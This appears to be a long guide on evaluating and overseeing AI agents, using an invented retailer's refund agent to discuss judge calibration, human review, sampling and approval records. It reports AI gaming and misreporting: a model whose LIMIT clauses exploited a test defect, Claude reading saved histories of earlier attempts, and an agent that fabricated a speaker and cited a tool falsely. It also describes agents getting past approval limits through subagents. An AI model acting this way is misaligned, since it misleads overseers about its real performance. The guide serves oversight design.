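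Suppose the retailer tries a new agent that is right as often as the old one but writes more persuasive messages. The evaluator now fails only 40% of the agent's bad work, down from 60%, and passes about 855 refunds. If the retailer corrects for the evaluator's mistakes using the old error rates, the agent's estimated success rate rises from 73% to 83%, entirely because the evaluator passes more bad work. Even if the new agent were right only 68% of the time, its corrected success rate would be 80%.

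Something like this happened in an experiment in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026). Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects, and two other models judged the answers. Fiedler measured each evaluator with Youden's J, which is $q_1 + q_0 - 1$, the denominator of the correction. A J of 1 means the evaluator is perfect, and a J of 0 means its verdict carries no information about whether the work is good.

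| Subject | Evaluator | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both evaluators were much worse at judging one model's answers than the other's. When Fiedler used the same error rates for both models, the corrected comparison could favour the less accurate model with high confidence. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, so in some of Fiedler's simulations the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

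An alternative called PPI++ starts from the success rate in a sample labelled by the clerks and uses the evaluator's verdicts only to adjust it. It performed better in these simulations, but it needs labels for each agent. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model anyway before sharing error rates, so sharing saves less labour than intended. When J is low, he advises caution with every estimate, whichever method produced it. The refund evaluator's J is 0.55, so the retailer should label some of a new agent's work before comparing that agent with the old one.

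### When the experts disagree

These tests treat the clerks' verdict as the truth. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, and assume that people either agree or have a procedure for settling their disagreements, which are common among experts.

OpenAI tested an automated grader against human judgement in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of work from 44 occupations, such as legal documents and engineering designs. Experienced professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which, taking over an hour per comparison on average. The researchers trained the grader to make the same comparisons. They scored a preference for the model's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's as 0, and defined agreement as one minus the difference between two scores. By this measure, agreement was 65.7% between the grader and the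 professionals, and 70.8% among the professionals themselves.

The automated grader scores nearly as high as another expert, but a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% on this scale. The experts score 20.8 points above 50% and the automated grader 15.7 points above it, about three-quarters as much. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and similar statistics less directly applicable to scores with three ordered values.

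The 65.7% also excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often couldn't handle or was less likely to grade reliably because, for example, it had no internet access and could run only Python code. The grader agreed less with the experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, possibly because it was based on GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't regard it as a full substitute for the experts.

An agreement rate of 71% among experts doesn't show why they disagree. Sometimes one of them has made a mistake. For example, a clerk may misread a delivery date and change the label when a colleague points it out. These mistakes matter most when bad work is rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 refunds are bad, and a clerk mistakenly marks 3% of the good ones as bad. That adds 29 false "bad" labels to the 30 correct ones, so a perfect evaluator would appear to catch only 30 of 59 bad refunds, or 51%. A second clerk should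 therefore check everything the first marks as bad.

In other cases, the requirement permits two answers. For example, a jacket worn once around the house could reasonably be called used or "unused". Both clerks have the same facts, and each may admit that the other's verdict is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It can also affect a single clerk, who might find both verdicts acceptable but has to enter one.

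Making raters choose a single answer hides cases where they think more than one is reasonable. If a clerk enters "good" and the evaluator "bad", the comparison records an error, even though both might have accepted either answer. Guerdan and colleagues instead let raters select every answer that could reasonably apply. They tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks and found that choosing an evaluator by its agreement with forced answers could yield one that performed up to 30% worse than the one their method selected.

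Their most striking example comes from judging whether online comments are toxic. When the researchers compared evaluators with forced answers, for which people had to choose one option, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small ranked second from last. Their own method ranked Mistral Small first. But the original data contained only forced answers, so the researchers had to assume what share of people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". In one version of the analysis, Sonnet remained the best choice when the assumed share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small overtook it at 30%. The example shows that the choice of evaluator can depend on how people handle doubtful cases, but it is weaker evidence that Mistral Small was the better evaluator.

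A cheaper remedy is to add a "both are reasonable" option to the form and tell people when to use it. Guerdan and colleagues found in simulations that one rating per item on such a form was as useful as three on an ambiguous form.

Someone still has to decide what happens to the worn jacket. Husain recommends appointing one domain expert to make the quality decisions because, in Willison's (2024) summary, one person scores more consistently than many. This is quick, but the expert can be consistently wrong, and with only one labeller there are no disagreements to notice. Guerdan and colleagues leave the decision to whoever will use the verdicts. A moderator might filter out every comment that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading, while someone else might remove only the clear cases.

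At the retailer, a senior clerk can correct a misread date. The manager responsible for the refund policy should decide whether a jacket worn once counts as unused, because that is a decision about what the company owes its customers, and should add the answer to the rubric. Until then, the retailer should accept either verdict on such cases when it tests the evaluator, and send those refunds to staff.

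### Reading the transcripts

An evaluator can agree with the experts on every case and still produce a misleading score if another part of the test is faulty. Buleandra found that a newer model beat its predecessor by nine points on a data analysis evaluation, and was about to report this to Anthropic's researchers as a real gain in capability. Before doing so, he read the transcripts and found that the newer model often added LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a database query returns. This happened to let it avoid a defect in the software that ran the tests, and much of the gain disappeared after he fixed the defect.

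Arize, which sells tools for inspecting transcripts, doesn't say how much of the nine points remained. But the story shows a problem that calibration can miss. The newer model may well have given more correct answers in that test, so experts who labelled the two models' final answers could have agreed with every verdict. They would have had no reason to suspect that the model would lose most of its advantage outside the test.

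The refund agent's test score could rise in the same way. If the retailer's test system, unlike the live one, stalls when an agent requests a customer's full order history, a new model that requests only the last five orders would pass more tests. It might do no better with real customers, or do worse with those returning an older order.

Anthropic describes a related fault in its internal tests. Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the saved history of earlier attempts, which the test system should have cleared. Anthropic now doesn't take a score at face value until someone has examined the evaluation and read some transcripts. The transcript of a failed run should show the reader what the agent did wrong, and the failure should seem fair. When a score changes, the most useful transcripts are pairs in which the old and new agents attempted the same task and got different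 verdicts, and the reader can look for the point where the two attempts diverged.

### Agreement with a mistaken standard

Calibration measures how closely an evaluator matches the people who labelled the sample, but not whether those people were right. Suppose the retailer's clerks have always refused refunds to people who received an item as a gift, because an old computer system could pay only the original buyer. The policy never required this, and the new system can pay anyone. An evaluator that learned this practice from the clerks' labels would pass every calibration test and keep refusing them.

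The procedure can even make a correct evaluator worse. If the evaluator follows the policy and passes a refund to someone who received the item as a gift, the comparison counts this as a false pass because the clerks would refuse the refund. An engineer who wants a better score will then revise the rubric until the evaluator fails such refunds. More labelled cases would only make the retailer more confident in the result, since every clerk would label them the same way.

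The evaluator's disagreements with the clerks are therefore worth reading before anyone counts them as its errors. According to Arize's write-up, disagreements often reveal weaknesses in the specification. In the gift case, an evaluator that has to give evidence for its verdicts would cite the policy, and the clerks would have to find the clause that supports their refusal. If they can't, the labels need correcting, and the retailer may owe money to customers it refused years ago.

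## What should human reviewers still check?

People can find mistakes like the clerks' error about gifts only by reading the cases, but reading all 1,000 daily refunds at three minutes each would take 50 hours of work a day. The retailer therefore has to choose where in the workflow its staff check cases, which determines the errors they can catch and whether anyone can still undo them.

### Five places to put a person

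| The person... | What they see | Errors they can catch | Can the retailer still undo them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| approves each action | One proposed payment or message | Wrong amount, wrong customer, breach of policy | Yes, because nothing has happened yet |
| reviews each result | The whole case, with its records | The same, plus missing steps and replies that contradict the payment | Only if the system holds the payment and reply until the review |
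| handles escalated cases | Cases that the agent or evaluator flagged | Gaps in the policy, unusual claims, conflicting records | Usually, because the agent has stopped |
| samples accepted work | A few finished cases of every kind | Errors that the agent and evaluator both missed | Often not in that case, but in time for later ones |
| changes the criteria | Patterns across many cases | A rule that is wrong or missing | In future cases; in earlier ones only if someone reopens them |

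Having clerks approve each action protects the individual customer best and costs the most. The refund agent could need two approvals per request, one to pay and one to write to the customer, so the clerks would face up to 2,000 approvals a day. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this kind of approval is impossible for an agent that plans and acts over a long task. It recommends matching oversight to the stakes, with a person involved above a certain value or when the customer is vulnerable. Approving everything would be possible for refunds, but it would still miss some errors, since a clerk who sees one payment at a time may not notice that two refunds of $60 belong to the same $120 order.

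The retailer can mix these arrangements. GitLab's *How to design a decision-grade pilot for agentic AI*, a software vendor's guide, describes four levels of authority for an agent: it can recommend an action, prepare one, act after approval, or act alone within limits and escalate exceptions. The refund agent can issue refunds up to $100 alone, escalating exceptions, but needs approval for larger ones.

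Reviewers also need records that show more than an agent's visible output. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback after seeing only its visible output. The agent never completed a full task, because the faults were in the code and the reviewers couldn't trace them from what they saw. Similarly, a clerk who reads only the refund agent's messages can't trace faults that lie elsewhere.

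### What a sample can show

Sampling accepted work is cheap, and simple arithmetic gives its limits. If a share $f$ of refunds is bad, the chance that $n$ random ones are all good is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a clean sample:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Refunds read, none bad | Clerk time | Failure rate is probably below | Chance that an agent with a 0.5% failure rate gives a clean sample |
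|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 hours | 5.8% | 78% |
| 300 | 15 hours | 1.0% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The last column matters if the manager wants proof that the agent fails less than 1% of the time. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time meets that standard, but a sample of 300 will usually contain at least one of its failures. One failure in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, so the clerks have to read more. They can spread the 300 over six days, at 50 a day, if neither the agent nor the mix of requests changes much in that time.

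The calculation also assumes that clerks recognise every bad refund they read. If they notice 70% of them, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the true rate below about 1.4%, instead of 1%. Sampling also measures the failure rate without fixing the bad refunds outside the sample. At a failure rate of 1%, the retailer has about ten bad refunds a day, and a daily sample of 50 would include one every two days on average.

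### Why escalated cases aren't enough

Human reviewers should also read some of the cases that neither the agent nor the evaluator flags. An agent escalates a case when something signals a problem, and a confident error gives no such signal. In the AppWorld runs that Advani analysed, a person who read only the runs that the agents had labelled as failures would have seen 24% of the actual failures.

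Sentry's *AI agent tradeoffs* (2026), a post on a software company's blog, describes an agent that a developer built to help people plan their time at a conference. When the developer asked it for famous speakers, it named Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and a person who doesn't exist. When asked for its source, the agent said it had taken Altman from the official data through a tool called getTracks. That tool had returned only the names and descriptions of conference tracks, with no speakers. The transcript listed a successful tool call, so the answer looked well supported until the developer opened the result. An automated check of names against the speaker database would have caught the error, but the developer thought of that check only after reading the transcript.

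Suppose the refund agent mishandles 30 requests a day and escalates 100, including 12 of the 30 it mishandled. The clerks who handle escalations will correct those 12 and never see the other 18. If the agent gets worse but more confident, the clerks could even see fewer errors. Escalating whenever two evaluators disagree helps somewhat, but in Kohli's test nine models were wrong on about 9% of the items they all agreed on. The clerks therefore also need to check a random sample of the cases that were not escalated.

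### Review under load

A person may read a case without examining it properly, especially when there are many more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI. Productivity was measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been added to the shared version. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

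By the end, each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
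| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and approved the remaining pull requests without giving them any.

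Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. After an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but it is weaker evidence that the lost reviews were unnecessary. Reverts per developer rose by 1.4 times, and their share fell only because pull requests rose faster. A revert also requires someone to notice the fault, and code that is merely hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because automated approval had become part of deciding what to merge. Similarly, the retailer's complaint rate could stay flat while wrong payments increased, since customers don't complain about those.

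Reviewers checked AI's work no less carefully than people's. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones got about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments than those written by people, although they merged faster on average.

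Other data suggest a more general decline in reviewers' attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found that human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds, including those with no trace of AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of the non-AI pull requests. The rate for AI ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap vanished when the study weighted the data by contributor. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the rate was below 30%, but it had been only about 50% before coding agents were in use.

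### Accepting the machine's answer

Besides time pressure, reviewers face automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. A clerk who approves a refund on a clearance lamp because the agent wrongly recommended it makes an error of commission. An error of omission is more likely when the clerk sees a row of green ticks from the evaluator and stops looking.

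The effect depends on how much work it takes to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. If "approve" takes one click at the retailer and "reject" opens a form with six fields, reviewers will approve some wrong refunds because rejecting them takes more work.

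People can also reject correct advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. When the AI's advice contradicted a participant's first answer, participants switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than that. The experiment did not test for errors of omission, and its participants had already committed to an answer, which probably made them harder to sway than a clerk who sees the agent's decision first.

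Reviewers can miss an agent's mistakes or overturn its correct decisions, and both errors matter when most of the agent's work is good. Suppose the agent gets 970 of 1,000 refunds right, and clerks who review them all correct 70% of the wrong ones but mistakenly overturn 2% of the right ones. They fix 21 refunds and make about 19 correct ones wrong, so the retailer pays for 50 hours of work to gain about two correct refunds.

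*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on a machine's answer when they have to decide before seeing it, so the clerk could review the order, the dates and the policy and make a decision before seeing the agent's. Explanations are less certain to help. They can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. A link to the warehouse record would therefore help the clerk more than a persuasive paragraph about why the jacket counts as unused.

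The retailer should also measure its reviewers' accuracy, as it does its evaluator's. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs its own validation, because workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can all weaken it. Each month, the retailer could slip 20 refunds with known errors and 20 sound ones into the clerks' queue, with the payments disabled, and count the clerks' mistakes.

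### What experts reject

People's main advantage over automated checks may be that they apply unwritten requirements. METR (2026) tested this in March with four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project. The maintainers reviewed 296 agent-written changes for tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. Most of the agent-written changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

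The maintainers would have merged only 68% of those human changes, so a single rejection is weak evidence that a change is bad. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate, so a model with 34% of its work accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests, and the models' maintainer scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

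Some rejected changes failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code, so they should not have passed the tests. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Whether these count as failures depends on the requirement. A user who wants the bug fixed may be satisfied, but the maintainer has to keep working with the code. The nearest equivalent at the retailer is a refusal that cites the correct rule in a tone no clerk would use.

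METR warns against reading this as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. However, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, and they might otherwise have rejected more of the agents' work.

In research, experts have found larger faults. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days for each, and $3,000 of model use. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both, scoring them two and one out of six. They objected that the data and experiments were poorly chosen and that the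 conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI had written them, might have preferred their own approach. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar faults.

The agents sent drafts of these papers for AI review over dozens of rounds, and their own reviewing never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews raised many of the points the authors made later. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and they responded to the criticism by adding caveats and carrying on. A person who read the criticism on the first day could have told them to start again, but by the sixth day the authors could only reject the result. For long tasks, an early review of the direction may therefore be worth more than a careful reading at the end.

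### How much agent work goes live unread?

Survey results differ widely, partly because the questions differ. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025, and 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025, and 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks (reported in Fortune, 2025). Two companies that sell automation and cloud services sponsored the July survey.

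A year later, VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reported a June survey of 157 organisations on whether they let agents put changes into live systems on automated evaluation alone. It found that 34% already allowed this for low-risk agents and 33% were building towards it within a year (66% combined, because of rounding). Another 22% ruled it out for the foreseeable future. The question was about code and system changes, so the answers don't cover refunds or reports. VentureBeat describes the sample as self-selected and the results as directional.

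*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a combined figure of 75% in July and 56% in August. The August figure covers organisations that deploy autonomous agents. Some of the drop probably comes from differences in who answered, since companies seldom change their release procedures that quickly, though they may also have become more cautious over the summer. The July sample was 108 enterprises, according to Renascence, a website that summarised that month's results.

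Survey results on agent autonomy can depend on how the question is worded. In Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026), a cloud company's survey of 200 leaders, 59.5% said that agents were already running autonomously in their live systems. But when asked how agents should handle incidents, only 8.5% preferred to have an agent do everything and people review its work afterwards, as Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (2026) reports. Some respondents evidently don't take "autonomous" to mean "unreviewed".

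About a third of the organisations in VentureBeat's June sample probably let some low-risk changes through without human review. None of these surveys measures the share of work that nobody reads. Review records do, but only for code. At He and colleagues' company, 32% of pull requests had no human review by April 2026. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found no outside review or comment on 79% of the merged pull requests that people had produced with AI.

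Many organisations cannot review everything their agents produce. Snowflake's *Putting Agentic Analytics to Work* presents an MIT Technology Review Insights survey of 400 executives, in which only 24% said they could evaluate all the insights from their data-analysis agents. Automated checks are not a reliable substitute. In VentureBeat's June survey, half of the organisations had released an agent or AI feature that passed their evaluations and then failed in front of a customer.

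### When less review is better

Some errors are less trouble than the review that would prevent them. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports that IT teams commonly let agents adjust the thresholds for system alerts but are more reluctant to let them write new code. Bad code in a live system can do more damage than a bad threshold, which takes a minute to reverse.

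The retailer can compare the two costs. Reviewing a kind of decision is worthwhile if

$$e\,d\,L > c + (1-e)\,w\,M$$

where $e$ is the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, $d$ is the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and $L$ is the loss that each correction prevents. On the other side, $c$ is the cost of a review, $w$ is the share of right decisions that the reviewer mistakenly overturns, and $M$ is what each such mistake costs. Suppose that $e$ is 3%, $d$ is 70%, $w$ is 2%, and three minutes of a clerk's time cost $1.50. A wrong refusal costs $200, as before, and a wrong payment costs the amount paid.

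| The agent's decision | Expected benefit of review | Expected cost of review | Review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $80 | $1.68 | $5.38 | No |
| Pay $400 | $8.40 | $5.38 | Yes |
| Refuse an $80 refund | $4.20 | $3.05 | Yes |

On these figures, it is worth reviewing refusals, even though no money moves, but not ordinary payments. Payments become worth reviewing at about $256, which suggests that the $100 approval limit is too low, though the limit may have other purposes, such as deterring fraud. All the inputs are invented, but the retailer could use the planted cases to measure $d$ and $w$.

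Being able to reverse an error lowers $L$. If the retailer pays in store credit that it can cancel, a wrong payment costs little until the customer spends it. But somebody has to notice an error before anyone can reverse it. If a customer accepts a wrong refusal and shops elsewhere, the retailer gets no chance to correct it.

Small errors can also become expensive when the agent repeats them. If it wrongly pays $20 on 5% of requests, the retailer loses $1,000 a day, even though no single error would justify a review. The daily sample helps here because 50 random refunds have a 92% chance of including at least one such error.

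Suppose the retailer has 60 refunds above the limit, 60 escalated cases and 100 refusals on a typical day. If clerks review all of these and sample 50 of the other accepted refunds, they read 270 cases in 13.5 hours, about a quarter of the time it would take to read everything. The manager should review their corrections each week. If the clerks keep overturning refusals of gifts, the criterion needs changing, or they will have to correct the same mistake every day.

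## Who is responsible for the acceptance criteria?

If the clerks keep overturning refused claims for gifts, an engineer can change the criterion in a few minutes, and the evaluator will apply the new one to the next request. But someone must first decide that the company wants to pay these claims, and be ready to defend that decision to the finance department, the customers it refused last year, and perhaps a court.

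### Which role makes which decision?

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, recommends naming an owner for each decision about an agent before it goes live. The deployment owner, who runs the workflow, defines the agent's job and remains accountable for its results. Subject-matter experts determine what acceptable performance looks like, engineers build the technical limits, and risk, compliance and legal staff approve the delegation. For the refund agent, the four decisions might divide like this:

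| Decision | Refunds manager (process owner) | Senior clerk (domain expert) | Engineering team | Risk or audit staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the requirement | Decides | Supplies real cases | Explains what the systems can record | Check it against the law and company rules |
| Define the criteria | Approves | Drafts them and tries them on cases | Turns them into checks and lists every choice it had to make | Challenge them, and can block them |
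| Apply the criteria | Reads the results | Labels samples and settles doubtful cases | Runs the evaluator but can't change the criteria | Test the evaluator on cases they choose |
| Accept the result | Accepts, within the refund budget | Approves single refunds above $100 | No part | Check that acceptance followed the rules |

This table assigns no decisions to the engineers, but in practice they often settle questions such as whether the 30 days end at posting or at the warehouse scan. Listing those choices lets the manager confirm or reverse them. The risk staff can object to a criterion but shouldn't write it, because they would then be checking their own work. The manager and the risk staff will sometimes disagree, and the World Economic Forum recommends deciding in advance who settles such disputes.

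A small retailer may have one person covering three of these columns. It could still pay an outside accountant to review 50 refunds every few months, which is weaker protection but much better than none.

### Separation of duties when the worker and evaluator are one model

Separation of duties means that whoever does a piece of work doesn't approve it. In a well-run accounts department, one employee requests a payment, another approves it, and a third compares the records with the bank statement. A thief then needs an accomplice, and a second person can catch an honest mistake. The rule works because the people involved have different interests, have different access to the company's systems, and tend to miss different things.

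Engineers can give a second copy of the agent's model different access through its own credentials. But the second copy has no job to lose if it approves a bad refund, and it is likely to miss much of what the first copy missed.

The retailer can therefore meet the access part of the rule completely by ensuring that neither copy can release money, edit the criteria or alter the log. The other parts need a different kind of check, at least where a mistake is expensive. Under the World Economic Forum's playbook, an agent's design is incomplete if the safety of any critical boundary depends solely on AI oversight. Paying a refund is such a boundary, so a database query should check each refund first, and a clerk should also check those above $100. Two copies of one model may be good enough for judging a reply's tone.

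The Australian Government's addendum on agents, part of its technical standard for AI, is less strict on this point. It requires agencies to test their agents for robustness, and the measures it lists include letting agents evaluate their own output in a second stage of reasoning, measuring success rates, and periodic re-validation. Self-evaluation may catch slips, but an agency can't count it as independent approval.

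Agents could also get round the rule by calling other agents. If the refund agent can't approve a $400 payment, it might ask a subagent to approve it. The World Economic Forum proposes limiting a subagent to the permissions that it and the calling agent both hold, so that no agent can pass on authority it lacks.

Separation must also cover changes to the criteria. Suppose 30 refunds a day fall between $100 and $150, with an average of $125. An engineer who raises the approval limit from $100 to $150 has in effect approved $3,750 of refunds a day without reviewing any of them. Someone with authority over the total sum affected should therefore have to approve any change to a criterion. Nobody whose bonus depends on the agent's pass rate should be able to change a criterion alone.

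### What an approval should record

Infosys' *Enterprise AI evaluation architecture*, a consultancy's article, uses an invented insurer to show the trouble with informal approvals. After its agent answers all 300 test prompts correctly, the insurer lets it state policy without review. Three months later, a customer asks whether it is too late to appeal a claim denied 46 days ago. The limit is 45 days, but the agent skips the policy lookup, infers a 60-day limit from a related product, and tells the customer to go ahead. The appeal fails, and the customer complains to the regulator, which asks who allowed the agent to state policy without review. The test scores are in a dashboard and the approval is in meeting minutes, with nothing connecting the two. The model has also been upgraded twice since the test, and nobody has rerun the test.

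Infosys recommends a record that ties each permission to the versions of the test cases and rubric, the scores, and the person who approved it. For the change to the rule on gifts, the retailer's record might look like this:

| Entry | Refund criteria, version 2 |
|---|---|
| Change and reason | People who received an item as a gift can claim, because the policy never excluded them |
| Versions tested | Refund policy, test cases, rubric, agent model, evaluator model |
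| Evidence | Clerks labelled 400 good and 400 bad refunds; the evaluator passed 96% of the good ones and failed 91% of the bad ones |
| Known weaknesses | Few cases of gifts bought with a gift card |
| Permission granted | The agent may pay up to $100 per order without staff approval |
| Approved by | The refunds manager and the head of risk, with the date |
| Who may change it | Anyone may propose a change; the senior clerk tests it; the two approvers sign it; engineers install it |
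| Ends | After six months, or when any version listed above changes |

The last row matters because an approval covers only the system that someone tested. Infosys notes that model providers sometimes upgrade a model without telling the companies that use it, so the running agent can differ from the approved one even if the retailer changes nothing. The retailer could ask its vendor for notice of upgrades and rerun a small set of cases every night to detect unannounced upgrades.

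The World Economic Forum's equivalent is a longer document called an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Its seven sections cover the agent's purpose, the setting it works in, what it may do, how software enforces the limits, the evidence from testing, a log of incidents and changes, and the signatures. The deployment owner and a separate risk owner must approve the draft before engineers build the live version. Expanding the agent's authority later requires new evidence and signatures. A complete profile for a refund agent could take weeks to write, but the playbook lets organisations adjust the detail to the risk.

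Writing everything down takes time and can also discourage corrections. A manager who needs two signatures to correct an obvious mistake may leave it uncorrected. The retailer could let the senior clerk suspend a criterion immediately and send the affected cases to staff while the approvers decide.

### What independent challenge means at a bank

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for years, because they use statistical models to price loans and estimate losses. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, expects banks to have their models validated by people independent of the models' developers and owners. A named senior manager takes overall responsibility for the arrangement. A bank that buys a model should still validate its own use of the model and compare the results with its own outcomes.

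American supervisors said in 2011 guidance, which they have since revised, that such a challenge is effective only if the challengers have the right incentives, enough competence, and enough influence to get a model changed. A model used as an evaluator may be competent, but it has no incentive of its own and only as much influence as the surrounding software gives it. If its verdict can send a reply back to the agent, it has some influence over that reply but none over the criterion, even when the criterion is wrong. A person has to challenge the criterion, and a junior analyst who can't delay a launch will struggle to do so.

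The retailer can't justify hiring a bank-style validation department for $80 refunds, but it can copy the cheaper parts by having someone outside the refunds team choose the test cases and giving that person the power to stop a release.

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations keep people meaningfully accountable for what agents do. To do this, it recommends dividing responsibility among the leaders who set an agent's goals and limits, the teams that build it, security staff and users, and specifying what outside suppliers are responsible for. This helps a retailer that builds its own agent, but one that buys an agent may find that the supplier has already defined success in its pricing.

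### Paying by result

Several vendors charge for customer-service agents by result instead of by user or by message. This appeals to buyers because they don't pay for failed attempts, but the bill then depends on how the vendor defines a result. Intercom and Zendesk, two large sellers of customer-service software, define it quite differently.

| | Intercom's Fin | Zendesk's AI agents |
|---|---|---|
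| List price per result | $0.99 | $1.50 |
| The customer gets an answer and stops replying | Counts as a resolution | Counts only if a language model decides that the conversation solved the problem |
| Waiting time | 24 hours when Fin works inside another company's helpdesk | 72 hours |
| The customer comes back | Intercom removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, even months later | No charge if the customer comes back within the 72 hours |
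| Staff take over | Intercom charges if the buyer wrote the handover into a procedure | No charge |

The Zendesk price comes from its listing on AWS's marketplace, and the 24 hours from Intercom's *Fin pricing*. Buyers with high volumes can negotiate.

Intercom calls it an "assumed resolution" when a customer leaves after its AI agent, Fin, gives an answer. Sher explains that leaving after a clarifying question doesn't count, because Fin never answered. Sher also states that Intercom never charges when a customer has asked for a person, but the same page later gives an exception. If the buyer has set Fin to collect information before handing over and the customer gives up during that step, the conversation still counts as resolved, which is strange because the customer asked for a person and didn't get one.

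Some buyers object to assumed resolutions. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on Intercom's forum, bosbeest argued that staff wouldn't write to a customer in the same chat unless the issue was still open. Intercom replied that a conversation counts as resolved even if staff reply after Fin, unless the customer asks for more help. This corrected what the company had told buyers at an event, where it said that a conversation wouldn't count if staff replied after Fin.

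In March 2026, Intercom also began charging for some handovers to staff. Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes* (2026) counts a handover that the buyer designed into a procedure as a success, because Fin did what the buyer wanted. It treats a handover under a general escalation rule as a safety net, which is free. The retailer sends about 60 refunds a day to staff because they exceed $100. The clerks receive the same cases either way, but the handovers add $1,782 to a 30-day bill if an engineer writes them into the refund procedure, and nothing if the engineer uses a general escalation rule.

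When a customer has been silent for 72 hours, Zendesk uses a language model to assess from the conversation text whether the request was satisfactorily resolved. A conversation that passes counts towards the buyer's paid allowance, while one that doesn't is free. Zendesk introduced the names "verified resolution" for the first and "contained resolution" for the second in May 2026.

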